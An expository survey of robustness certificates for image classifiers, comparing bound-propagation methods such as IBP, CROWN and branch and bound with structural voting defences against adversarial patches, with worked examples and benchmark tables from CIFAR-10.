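# Structural and Bound-Propagation Certificates for Neural Networks

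## What a robustness certificate is and where its proof can come from

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change of a stated kind to one particular input can alter a neural network's answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, because small deliberate changes to a picture can mislead them badly. In *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) give the example of stickers that make an autonomous vehicle mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

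Such a proof can follow from how a network's inputs connect to its outputs, regardless of what the network has learned, or from a calculation with the learned weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Both kinds of proof use the same few definitions.

### Scores, margins and allowed changes

A classifier takes an input x, such as a list of an image's pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and computes one score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The score margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival. If a network gives "cat" 4.0 and "dog" 2.5, the margin of cat over dog is 1.5. The answer stays "cat" as long as its margin over every other class is above zero.

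An attacker tries to push some margin below zero. The threat model fixes what the attacker may do: it is the exact set of altered inputs, written 𝒜(x), that the attacker may substitute for x. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, accordingly treat certification as a minimisation problem. For an input x with correct class y, the certificate has to establish that

$$\min_{x' \in \mathcal{A}(x)} \left( f(x')_y - f(x')_k \right) > 0 \quad \text{for every other class } k.$$

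Nobody has to find the minimum itself. Any number that provably lies below the minimum will do, provided it is still positive.

One of the two threat models that recur in the literature on these certificates is the l-infinity perturbation, in which the attacker may change every input value by up to a small amount ε. The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The attack moves each pixel by ε in the direction that increases the network's error. The altered image looks the same to a person, but it changed the output of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier at the time, from "panda" to "gibbon".

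In a patch attack, by contrast, the attacker can change only the pixels in one small contiguous region, but can choose where it lies and set its pixels to any values. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and the classifier VGG16 labelled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker on the table without covering the banana, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

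Researchers usually model a patch as a square of fixed size. An attacker who controls the square can leave part of it unchanged, so a certificate against the square also covers every shape that fits inside it. In both threat models, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights and the defence.

### Why surviving known attacks proves nothing

The obvious way to check a defence is to attack it and count how often the network still answers correctly. An attack can choose its inputs cleverly, but it tests only a sample of them because the allowed set is so large. On a 32 by 32 colour image, for example, a 5 by 5 patch has 784 possible positions, and its 75 colour values, with 256 levels each, allow roughly 10^180 patterns at each position.

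Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, showed how misleading such a test can be. They took two published defences that clean an image before the classifier receives it. Local gradient smoothing damps regions where neighbouring pixel values change abruptly, as they do inside an adversarial patch. Digital watermarking masks dense clusters of pixels to which the classification error is unusually sensitive. Chiang and colleagues first ran a standard gradient-based attack that ignored the cleaning step, and largely reproduced the good results in the original papers. They then adapted the attack to each defence. For smoothing, they computed gradients through the smoothing operation. Watermarking contains a step without usable gradients, so the attack treated that step, on the backward pass only, as if it left the image unchanged.

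| Patch size (pixels) | Smoothing, attack ignores it | Smoothing, attack accounts for it | Watermarking, attack ignores it | Watermarking, attack accounts for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52 × 52 | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

The percentages are accuracies under attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the smallest patch covers about 2% of the picture. The attacker was also weak, since it could place patches only in the corners. The original figures were sound measurements of one attack, but they did not establish how robust the defences were.

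Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, benchmarked eleven defences for networks that locate objects in a scene, and found that attacks designed around a defence still substantially bypass many of them. Local gradient smoothing, for example, fails when the attacker also optimises for smooth patches. Another defence, PAD, held up well, apparently because it relies on a large segmentation model that is difficult for an attacker to optimise through. In one comparison, using an existing attack with a single patch, PAD and another uncertified defence kept average precision (a standard detection score out of 100) above 80, while two certified detectors scored between 68 and 72. A heuristic defence may well do better than a certified one against existing attacks, but future attacks may overcome the optimisation difficulty that seems to protect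 PAD.

Accuracy under attack can only overstate a network's real robustness, because a better attack may exist, while certificates can only understate it, because some robust inputs may not have one. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that also have a certificate for the stated threat model, so it can never exceed clean accuracy.

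Chiang and colleagues built the first certified patch defence in the same paper and reported all three quantities for it. With patches of 5 by 5 pixels on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 images in ten classes, their models averaged 33.9% clean accuracy, 29.1% accuracy under attack and 24.9% certified accuracy. The true accuracy under the worst possible patch lies between the last two figures, allowing for sampling error, since they ran the attack on only 400 images. Undefended networks had about twice the clean accuracy, 66.5%, but only 0.4% accuracy under the same attack.

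### Sound, complete, and certified for which input

A verifier is a procedure that issues certificates. It is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it settles every property, given enough time. A certificate is a proof only if the verifier is sound. Completeness is useful but not required, and Li and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete for the standard networks they consider, which makes it infeasible in practice for large ones.

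Most verifiers are incomplete. When one fails to certify an image, either an attack exists or the verifier's analysis was too coarse to rule one out, and the failure alone does not show which. Both kinds of certificate compared here are usually incomplete, although a bound-propagation verifier can become complete by splitting a hard problem into easier cases.

It can also be unclear which input a certificate is for. Published certified accuracies count clean test images with known labels, but a system in use receives images that someone may already have altered. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the standard practice, which is to run the verifier on each received image, use the prediction if it is certified, and abstain otherwise. This works for l-infinity perturbations because the allowed set is symmetric. If an attacker could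 turn the clean image into the received one, then the clean image lies within the allowed set around the received one, so a certificate for the received image also covers the clean image.

The same argument applies to patches in principle, since pasting the original pixels back is itself a patch. However, *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that a common family of patch defences cannot use it. These defences cover parts of an image with masks and certify the image if the predictions agree under every pair of masks. Suppose a clean image passes this check and a patch then changes the underlying classifier's answer. Some mask hides the whole patch and restores the old answer. Because the old and new answers disagree, the patched image fails the check. The defence may still return the right label for it, but without a certificate.

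### The dividing line

A classifier called BagCert, from Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, allows a precise statement of the difference between the two kinds of proof. BagCert has two stages. The first, f with weights θ, produces a grid of local outputs, each of which votes for or against each class on the basis of a small part of the image. The second stage adds up the votes. Write x′ for the image x after the attacker has pasted patch p at location l, and u for a position in the grid. Metzen and Yatsura define an output dependency map, which in slightly simplified notation is

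$$R(l) = \{\, u : f_\theta(x')_u \neq f_\theta(x)_u \ \text{ for some } x,\ p \text{ and } \theta \,\}.$$

R(l) contains every grid position whose output a patch at l could change for some image, some patch and some setting of the weights. Because this covers all possible weights, a patch at l cannot affect a position outside R(l), however the network was trained. The certification argument uses only properties of this sort, which Metzen and Yatsura describe as "valid for any choice of model parameters".

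The receptive field, the part of the input that can influence a given output, determines R(l). In one of the CIFAR-10 versions of BagCert, each output depends on a window of 7 by 7 pixels, and the output grid has 32 by 32 positions. A 5 by 5 patch therefore overlaps the windows of at most 11 by 11 outputs, or 121 out of 1,024. The certificate assumes the most harmful possible vote from each of these 121 outputs and checks whether the correct class still wins with the votes of the other 903.

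A bound-propagation certificate uses the network's actual weights rather than considering what other weights it might have had. It starts from the range of values that the attacker can give each pixel and computes, layer by layer, ranges that contain every value the later neurons can reach. If the lowest score in the correct class's range exceeds the highest score in every other class's range, the image is certified.

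A single connection shows the difference. Suppose one local output equals 0.01 times a pixel inside the patch, plus terms that depend on pixels outside it. The pixel can range from 0 to 1, so bound propagation proves that the attacker can shift this output by at most 0.01. The dependency map only lists the output as affected, so a structural proof assumes the attacker controls it. If retraining changes the weight to 5, the old bound no longer holds and the verifier has to compute a new one. The dependency map stays the same, even if the weight becomes zero.

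Ignoring the weights works poorly for an ordinary deep network, where nearly every output depends on nearly every pixel. The survey by Xiang and colleagues puts the receptive field of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, at 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the 224-by-224 images on which such networks commonly run. R(l) then contains everything, and no votes are left to base a proof on. Structural defences therefore have to create outputs that the patch cannot influence. BagCert does this inside the network, with small receptive fields. Other defences keep the network unchanged and show it many ablations, which are copies of the image with everything outside a chosen region hidden. They count one vote per copy, and a patch can influence only the copies in which it is at least partly visible. Masking defences hide a region and keep the rest, using enough masks that at least one covers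 the patch wherever it lies.

The phrase "any choice of model parameters" applies only to the step from votes to certificate. The votes come from the trained network, and BagCert needs one ordinary forward pass per image to obtain them. A badly trained BagCert has the same dependency map as a good one but certifies far fewer images, because it has too few correct votes to withstand the loss of 121. Retraining can therefore add a certificate for one image and remove one for another. Both structural and bound-propagation certificates apply to individual inputs, not to a network as a whole.

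### Names in the literature

"Structural" is a descriptive label here, not an established term. Papers on patches name defences after their mechanism. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates voting-based defences, masking-based defences and interval bound propagation, the simplest form of bound propagation. The survey by Xiang and colleagues divides defences into bound propagation, small receptive fields and masking. It places voting schemes under small receptive fields because an ablated copy of the input also limits what each vote can depend on.

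The broader literature distinguishes white-box certificates, which require access to a model's architecture and weights, from black-box certificates, which require only its predictions. This distinction is similar to the one between structural and bound-propagation certificates, but not identical, since BagCert's proof needs the architecture but not the weights. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (2023), which certifies networks that operate on graphs by following the paths along which information can travel, uses the term "gray-box" for a similar middle position. Randomized smoothing, the best-known black-box method, is neither structural nor based on bound propagation. It adds random noise to the input many times, about 2,000 in the setting of Zargarbashi and colleagues, and derives its guarantee from the statistics of the noise, not from which outputs depend on which inputs.

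### Where the two kinds part

Structural and bound-propagation certificates differ in four ways. First, accepting the proof requires trusting different things, since a short counting argument and a long numerical computation can go wrong in different places. Second, the two kinds can represent different attacks. An l-infinity perturbation can change every pixel, so a dependency map shows no unaffected outputs, whereas ranges of pixel values can describe such a perturbation and a patch equally well. Third, where both kinds apply, as they do for patches, they can differ in how many images they certify and how much clean accuracy they lose. Fourth, the computation they require grows at very different rates as networks get larger, depending on whether the proof has to work through the network's weights.

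## The case for computing bounds through the weights

A trained network is a fixed function, and whoever runs it knows every weight exactly. Whether an allowed change to the input alters the answer is therefore a mathematical question, and researchers who work on bound propagation see no reason to ignore the weights when answering it. The weights determine how strongly a pixel affects an output, in which direction, and whether its effects along two paths cancel, none of which a dependency map shows.

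The proof also applies to the network that will actually run. The verifier bounds the scores this network would compute, without adding a voting stage or hiding any part of the image. However, LeCates and Wu (2026) note in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that the leading tools use floating-point arithmetic, so their guarantees hold only up to rounding error.

The same calculation can prove much more than robustness, because it needs only a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual comparison of verification tools whose specifications join input and output constraints with "and" and "or". These specifications can express robustness around an image, or a safety rule that an aircraft collision-avoidance network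 must obey over a range of positions and speeds. The 2026 edition introduced a specification language that can also state properties of several networks at once.

Bound propagation needs little modification to check a new property. To check that one output never exceeds another, LeCates and Wu's tool appends a linear layer that subtracts the second from the first, then bounds the result. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) applies bound propagation to a problem with no attacker. It bounds Shapley values, which measure how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, and narrows the bounds until it reaches the exact values.

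### Intervals, layer by layer

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. These intervals form a box with centre c and radius r, which is half the box's width in each direction. For an l-infinity perturbation of an image x, the first box has centre x and radius ε for every pixel.

The networks in question alternate between two operations. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. A linear layer turns the box into a new one with

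$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| contains the absolute value of each weight. The absolute values appear because an input with radius r and weight w can shift the output by at most |w|r in either direction, and in the worst case all the inputs push the same way. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends of each interval:

$$l = c' - r', \quad u = c' + r', \qquad [l, u] \mapsto [\max(0, l),\ \max(0, u)].$$

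The midpoint and half-width of the new interval are the centre and radius for the next layer. With lower bounds on the class scores underlined and upper bounds overlined, the final check for the correct class y is

$$\underline{f}_y > \overline{f}_k \quad \text{for every other class } k.$$

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, give a network small enough to check by hand. Its output is 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies in [−2, 2], so its ReLU lies in [0, 2], and so does the output. This short calculation proves that the output is never negative, and in this case the computed range is exact.

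*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example where IBP does worse. Let x₁ and x₂ again lie in [−1, 1], and let a layer compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Each output lies in [−2, 2]. If the next layer adds them, IBP puts y₁ + y₂ in [−4, 4]. But the sum equals 2x₁, so its true range is [−2, 2]. To reach 4, y₁ and y₂ would both have to equal 2, which would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at once.

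IBP takes absolute values at each layer separately, so the positive and negative weights on x₂ add up when they should cancel. *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* (Durand, 2025) gives a shorter example, in which interval arithmetic places x − x in [−1, 1] for x in [0, 1].

Such errors compound with depth. Durand illustrates this with a square that turns by 45 degrees at every step. An upright box around the turned square is √2 times as wide as the square, and the next step has to start from that box. After ten turns, the box is 32 times as wide as the square. Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw the same growth in classifiers of handwritten digits when they used IBP instead of a tighter method for some intermediate bounds to save memory. The final bounds changed by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by up to 792 in a network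 with six such layers.

### Straight lines in place of intervals

An interval doesn't record which inputs produce which values. Linear relaxation keeps that information by bounding each score with a linear function of the input. CROWN, the standard method of this kind, handles linear layers exactly because a linear function of a linear function is linear. In the example above, it gives 2x₁ and therefore the correct range.

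Only ReLU needs an approximation, and not for every neuron. If the value z entering a neuron is certain to be positive, ReLU leaves it alone; if z is certain to be negative, the result is zero. The difficult neurons are the unstable ones, for which the range [l, u] of z includes both signs. CROWN encloses their ReLU between two lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

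The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve over the range. The lower line passes through the origin, with a slope α that the verifier can set.

A small extension of the two-neuron example shows how the proof runs. Suppose that the correct class always scores 2.5 and its only rival scores s = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂). The largest value that s can really take is 2, so the margin never falls below 0.5 and a certificate ought to exist. IBP bounds each ReLU by 2 and s by 4, which yields a margin of −1.5 and no certificate. CROWN works backwards from the output:

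1. It writes the margin in terms of the last neurons, as 2.5 − ReLU(y₁) − ReLU(y₂).
2. It replaces each ReLU with a line. Both terms have a minus sign, so a lower bound on the margin needs the upper lines. With l = −2 and u = 2 these are y₁/2 + 1 and y₂/2 + 1, and the margin is at least 0.5 − (y₁ + y₂)/2.
3. It substitutes the linear layer. Since y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, the margin is at least 0.5 − x₁.
4. It takes the worst input in the box, x₁ = 1, and obtains −0.5.

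For a deeper network, we repeat the second and third steps for each layer until only the input remains. The bound has improved from −1.5 to −0.5, which is still not enough.

The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier needs ranges for the inner neurons before it can bound the output. LeCates and Wu's tool first computes rough ranges with IBP, then tightens them with extra backward passes that start from the inner layers. Narrower ranges leave fewer unstable neurons and bring the two lines closer together for those that remain unstable.

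Choosing the free slope α well can tighten the bound further. In the example, setting both slopes to 1 gives a lower bound on s of y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which can be as low as −2, while setting both to 0 gives 0, the true minimum. The best slope varies by neuron and by image. CROWN sets it by a fixed rule, whereas α-CROWN starts from CROWN's slopes and adjusts them by gradient steps to tighten the final bound, repeating the backward pass each time. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so if the search misses the best slopes, the bound is looser but still sound.

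### Splitting into cases

No choice of slope helps in the example, because its margin depends on the upper lines, which have no free parameter. Branch and bound deals with this by picking an unstable neuron and recomputing the bounds separately for its positive and negative cases.

If y₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU is zero and s is at most y₂/2 + 1, which is at most 2. The margin is then at least 0.5, so this case is verified. If y₁ ≥ 0, the upper bound on s is still 3, so the verifier splits the second neuron as well. Then s equals 2x₁ when y₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ when y₂ ≤ 0, and neither can exceed 2. These three cases cover every allowed input, so the image is certified.

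Splitting does not always tighten the bounds by itself. *Closing the Loop* (2026), on the verification of neural controllers, explains that ordinary bound propagation bounds each neuron independently and cannot pass the condition that defines a case on to the others. Take the case in which y₁ and y₂ are both at least zero. Over the whole input box, s = 2x₁ can be as low as −2. Yet the two conditions together force x₁ ≥ 0, so within this case s cannot be negative. β-CROWN uses the conditions by subtracting multiples of them:

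$$\min_{x:\ y_1 \ge 0,\ y_2 \ge 0} s \;\;\ge\;\; \max_{\beta_1, \beta_2 \ge 0}\ \min_{x}\ \left( s - \beta_1 y_1 - \beta_2 y_2 \right).$$

The inequality holds because the subtracted terms are never negative where the case applies. With both multipliers at 1, the right-hand side becomes 2x₁ − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 0, the exact minimum. β-CROWN optimises the multipliers together with the slopes α. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that this avoids a separate linear program for every case, and that a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases in parallel.

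For ReLU networks, the procedure is complete. Each neuron has two cases, so the splitting must end. Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear within each case, and the remaining problem can be solved exactly. The solution either confirms the margin or gives a working attack. However, n unstable neurons can require 2ⁿ cases, which is more than a billion for n = 30. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

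Search time in practice depends heavily on which neurons the verifier splits first. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that combines the techniques above, usually tries one split on each promising neuron before choosing one. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried two successive splits near the start of the search, where a poor choice causes the most duplicated work. With this change, verifiers solved up to 57% more problems. α,β-CROWN came first among the thirteen tools in VNN-COMP 2026. Ladner and colleagues list several additions to its core method, including cutting planes, extra constraints that tighten the bounds between splits.

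### Are the bounds too loose to be useful?

The usual complaint about bound propagation is largely justified for networks that were not trained for verification. Mao and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks, which learn from attacked images and resist attacks well. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, a change of two brightness levels out of 255, one such network withstood a strong suite of attacks on 72.4% of test images. A complete verifier then spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten images and certified none of them. Li and colleagues had earlier reported more encouraging results for small models, finding that complete verifiers can certify high robustness in some networks with strong empirical defences.

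Part of the looseness is unavoidable. Mao and colleagues note that the error of IBP grows exponentially with depth. Linear relaxation also has a limit, as the two-neuron example shows. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both y₁ and y₂ equal 1, and so do their ReLUs. But any convex region that encloses the ReLU curve over [−2, 2] must contain the straight segment from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), which passes through (1, 1.5). A method that encloses each neuron in its own convex region therefore has to allow 1.5 for both outputs, for a total of 3. To prove that the total never exceeds 2, a verifier has to consider the two neurons jointly or split them into cases.

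Li and colleagues cite a proof of a more general result. Suppose a complete verifier can certify an input up to radius ε₀. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier is guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of ε₀ for every network. They add that linear relaxations are also much looser than complete verification in practice.

Branching recovers a good deal of this loss on suitable networks. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) quotes published results for both incomplete verification and branch and bound. On CIFAR-10, branch and bound raised the share of test images certified from 51.35% to 63.24% for one network at ε = 2/255, but only from 34.64% to 35.44% for another at 8/255. Much of the benefit comes early. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, their comparison of training methods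 came out the same, and the total verification time for one method fell from 1,311 to 208 hours.

### Training a network on its own bounds

The impossibility result concerns the worst network, and developers can choose which network they build. Certified training makes the bounds part of the training objective. For each rival class k, IBP gives a proven lower bound on the margin, $\underline{m}_k = \underline{f}_y - \overline{f}_k$, and the training loss is

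$$\mathcal{L} = \log\Big( 1 + \sum_{k \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_k} \Big).$$

The training loss is ordinary cross-entropy with each margin replaced by its proven lower bound, so no allowed attack can produce a larger loss. With a single rival class, a proven margin of −1.5 gives a loss of about 1.70, and a margin of +0.5 gives about 0.47. Training lowers this loss by adjusting the weights to raise the proven margins.

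Training at the full ε from the first step works badly because the intervals grow explosively through the untrained layers. The original IBP training therefore raised ε gradually over hundreds of epochs while shifting emphasis from the ordinary loss to the certified one. Later researchers shortened this schedule with initial weights that keep the growth of the intervals constant, a penalty that stabilises early training, and normalisation before each ReLU. Some also dropped the gradual shift between the two losses. Kaulen and colleagues found that dropping it was a mistake, and that IBP benefits from longer schedules and more weight on the ordinary loss.

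Tighter bounds often make a worse training objective than looser ones. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark at 8/255, plain IBP reached 35.28% certified accuracy, while CROWN-IBP, which adds linear relaxation for the output, reached 32.59%. One proposed explanation is that losses built on tighter relaxations are less smooth and can jump when the weights change slightly, which makes gradient descent less reliable.

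The other explanation is that IBP training produces networks on which interval bounds are themselves tight. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) takes this explanation from earlier work. The two-neuron example suggests how this happens. The input x₂ has no effect on y₁ + y₂ but accounts for half the width of the computed interval. Training on that interval shrinks the weights on x₂, so the interval approaches the true range. A loss based on CROWN would already use the exact range, so it would not push those weights down.

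Tighter bounds sometimes train better networks than loose ones. At a radius of 2/255, after careful tuning, Kaulen and colleagues' CROWN-IBP networks certified 60.94% of images with a clean accuracy of 76.33%, against 55.99% and 69.18% for IBP. Certified accuracy at that radius was highest when training kept more weight on the tighter bounds until the end, whereas training at 8/255 had to phase them out almost completely.

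Training for tight intervals also removes weights that a classifier could have used, which lowers clean accuracy. The most successful recent methods therefore tighten the intervals less. SABR finds an approximately worst-case input with an attack and propagates only a small box around it. MTL-IBP adds a small multiple of the IBP loss to the loss on attacked images. AD-CERT also uses an IBP term, but trains the network to reproduce on attacked images the predictions that an adversarially trained teacher network makes on clean ones. As Melis and colleagues reduced the weight of AD-CERT's IBP term, clean accuracy kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. None of these losses is a true upper bound on the damage an attacker can do, but the certificates are still valid because a sound verifier computes them after training.

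### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives recent percentages for l-infinity perturbations. CC-Dist, the method of *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), also learns from an adversarially trained teacher. SortNet is a special architecture that does not use ReLU.

| Method and source of the figures | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
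|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (Kaulen and colleagues) | 69.18 | 55.99 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| SABR (Kaulen and colleagues) | 81.96 | 64.11 | 54.93 | 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP (Kaulen and colleagues) | 79.87 | 64.54 | 54.18 | 35.27 |
| CC-Dist (Melis and colleagues) | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet (Melis and colleagues) | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

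The standard seven-layer network in this research reaches a clean accuracy of 91.27% with ordinary training. At 2/255, the leading methods have a clean accuracy roughly ten points lower and certify nearly two thirds of all test images. At 8/255, they misclassify almost half of the test images even without an attack and certify little more than a third. Certified accuracy also depends on the task. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, AD-CERT certifies 93.98% of test images at the much larger ε of 0.3.

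The differences between the best ReLU methods are too small to rank them with confidence. Kaulen and colleagues found that retraining with a different random seed can shift results by about half a point, which is roughly AD-CERT's lead over their MTL-IBP network at 2/255. Researchers also commonly choose their training settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on separate images, every method did worse at 2/255 and nearly all results were worse at 8/255, so the published figures are somewhat too high.

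On networks trained in this way, the verifier leaves few images undecided. The AD-CERT network for 8/255 withstands a strong suite of attacks on 36.69% of images, and α,β-CROWN certifies 35.84%, so the attacks and the verifier both fail on less than 1% of images. At 2/255, they both fail on 3.3%. The remaining objection to loose bounds is that training has to sacrifice accuracy to tighten them. AD-CERT's teacher for 8/255 has the same architecture as the certified network, but its clean accuracy is 73.55%, almost twenty points higher, and it withstands the attacks on 41.99% of images. The verifier certified none of the ten images tried on that teacher.

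Progress at the larger radius, 8/255, has nearly stopped. An IBP network from 2021 certified 34.97%, less than one point below the best ReLU result of 2026. SortNet does considerably better at this radius with a different kind of bound. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 by design, so no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. A margin greater than 2ε therefore certifies the prediction without relaxing individual neurons.

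## The case for certificates from structure

A patch attacker can change a few pixels arbitrarily but cannot alter the rest of the image. Structural certificates rely on this limit. If a classifier combines many separate pieces of evidence and the patch can reach only a few of them, a proof can assume the attacker controls those few and check whether the others still determine the decision. The proof doesn't depend on how the network computes each piece, so the network's size, depth and sensitivity to altered pixels don't matter. Bound propagation has to track the patch's effect through every layer, with bounds that loosen along the way, whereas a structural proof only requires listing and counting the pieces the patch can reach.

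### Voting by columns and blocks

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, gave this argument its simplest form. Their defence shows the base classifier one vertical band of the image at a time, with everything else hidden, counts each prediction as a vote, and returns the class with the most votes. An image w pixels wide yields w bands, one for each starting column, because a band that runs off the right edge continues at the left. Hidden pixels receive a special value, encoded in extra colour channels, that no real pixel can have, so a hidden region differs from a black one.

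Suppose the patch is m pixels wide and occupies columns i to i + m − 1. A band of width s that starts at column j occupies columns j to j + s − 1. The two overlap exactly when

$$i - s + 1 \;\le\; j \;\le\; i + m - 1,$$

and this range contains m + s − 1 starting columns. Every other band has the same visible pixels before and after the attack, so its vote cannot change.

Write n_c for the number of votes for class c. At worst, the attack takes m + s − 1 votes from the leading class and gives them all to one rival, which lowers the vote margin by twice that number. Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of the class that comes first in a fixed order. Their theorem states that class c wins under every m by m patch if

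$$n_c \;\ge\; \max_{k \neq c}\big( n_k + \mathbf{1}[c > k] \big) + 2(m + s - 1).$$

The term in square brackets equals 1 when the rival k comes earlier in the order, since k would then win a tie and c would need one extra vote.

On an image 32 pixels wide, with a patch 5 pixels wide and bands 4 pixels wide, the patch affects 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 votes, and the required margin is 16. If the winner comes before the rival in the tie-breaking order, 24 votes to 8 is just enough, because the attacker can only force a 16–16 tie, which the winner wins. If the rival comes first, the winner needs 25 votes to 7.

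The patch's height doesn't affect the certificate, because every band runs from top to bottom. A certificate for a 5 by 5 patch therefore also covers a patch 5 pixels wide and 32 high. A wider patch is harder to certify against because it touches more bands. A patch 24 pixels wide and 1 high has one pixel fewer than a 5 by 5 square, but it touches 27 of the 32 bands. Metzen and Yatsura found that such shapes reduce column voting's certified accuracy to nearly zero.

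Square blocks avoid this weakness. A block of s by s pixels can start at any pixel of the image, and it overlaps an m by m patch at m + s − 1 positions both horizontally and vertically. The patch therefore affects (m + s − 1)² votes, and the required margin becomes 2(m + s − 1)², with the same allowance for ties. With 12-pixel blocks on a 32 by 32 image, a 5-pixel patch affects 256 of the 1,024 votes, the same fraction as with 4-pixel columns. Each vote also uses a similar number of pixels, 144 for blocks and 128 for columns. But blocks need 1,024 predictions per image, compared with 32 for columns. Levine and Feizi also certified more images with columns when they tested square patches, though the difference on CIFAR-10 was small.

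Keeping the visible pixels together makes them less likely to include an attacked pixel. An earlier defence by Levine and Feizi kept randomly scattered pixels instead. On an 8 by 8 image with a 3 by 3 patch, four scattered pixels include at least one attacked pixel 46% of the time, whereas a 2 by 2 block overlaps the patch in only 25% of its positions. Scattering also allows about 4 × 10^73 ways to keep 45 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, so the earlier defence had to sample ablations, and its certificates held only with high probability. With 32 columns, the later defence counts every vote, so its certificate is exact.

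The theorem holds for any base classifier that always gives the same vote for the same visible pixels. The classifier can vote for several classes or for none. In Levine and Feizi's implementation, it votes for each class whose score exceeds a threshold. Being able to abstain matters on MNIST, where many columns are entirely black and a forced vote would be a guess. Certified accuracy on their validation images was 53% with the threshold and 22% without it.

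### Checking each patch position separately

Levine and Feizi's test is more conservative than necessary because it assumes that all the affected votes currently belong to the leading class. Under that assumption, the attacker can reduce the margin by two with each vote. But some of these votes may already belong to the rival class, and the attacker gains nothing by controlling them.

Metzen and Yatsura's BagCert takes this into account. For each patch position l, it sets aside the affected votes R(l), computes the margin among the rest, and then awards every affected vote to the rival. Let v be 1 if output u votes for a given class and 0 otherwise. The correct class y is safe if

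$$\min_{k \neq y} \sum_{u \notin R(l)} \left( v_{u,y} - v_{u,k} \right) \;>\; |R(l)| \quad \text{for every position } l.$$

In the earlier example with 32 columns, class A has 23 votes and class B has 9. The margin of 14 falls short of 16, so Levine and Feizi's test does not certify the prediction. But if the B votes are evenly spread, three or four columns apart, any eight neighbouring columns contain at least two of them. A patch therefore affects at most six A votes, which leaves A with at least 17 unaffected votes and B with at most 7. This margin of at least 10 exceeds the eight affected votes, so A still wins, by 17 to 15 in the worst case, even if the attacker gives all eight to B.

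Let M be the overall margin over a rival, and D the part of it that comes from the affected votes. BagCert's position-by-position test requires M − D > |R(l)|. Since D is at most |R(l)|, the test always passes when M > 2|R(l)|, which is Levine and Feizi's condition apart from ties. It can also pass when the overall margin is smaller. On CIFAR-10, the position-by-position test raised BagCert's certified accuracy by about three percentage points. Clean accuracy stayed the same because the votes did not change, and the extra time was negligible because a table of running sums gives the totals for all rectangular windows at once.

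Metzen and Yatsura also prove a more general condition for classifiers that combine votes in ways other than addition. For each patch position, they construct a worst-case grid in which every affected output votes against the correct class and for all its rivals, then apply the classifier's second stage to it. The image is safe if the correct class wins for every position, provided that extra votes for a class can never lower its score.

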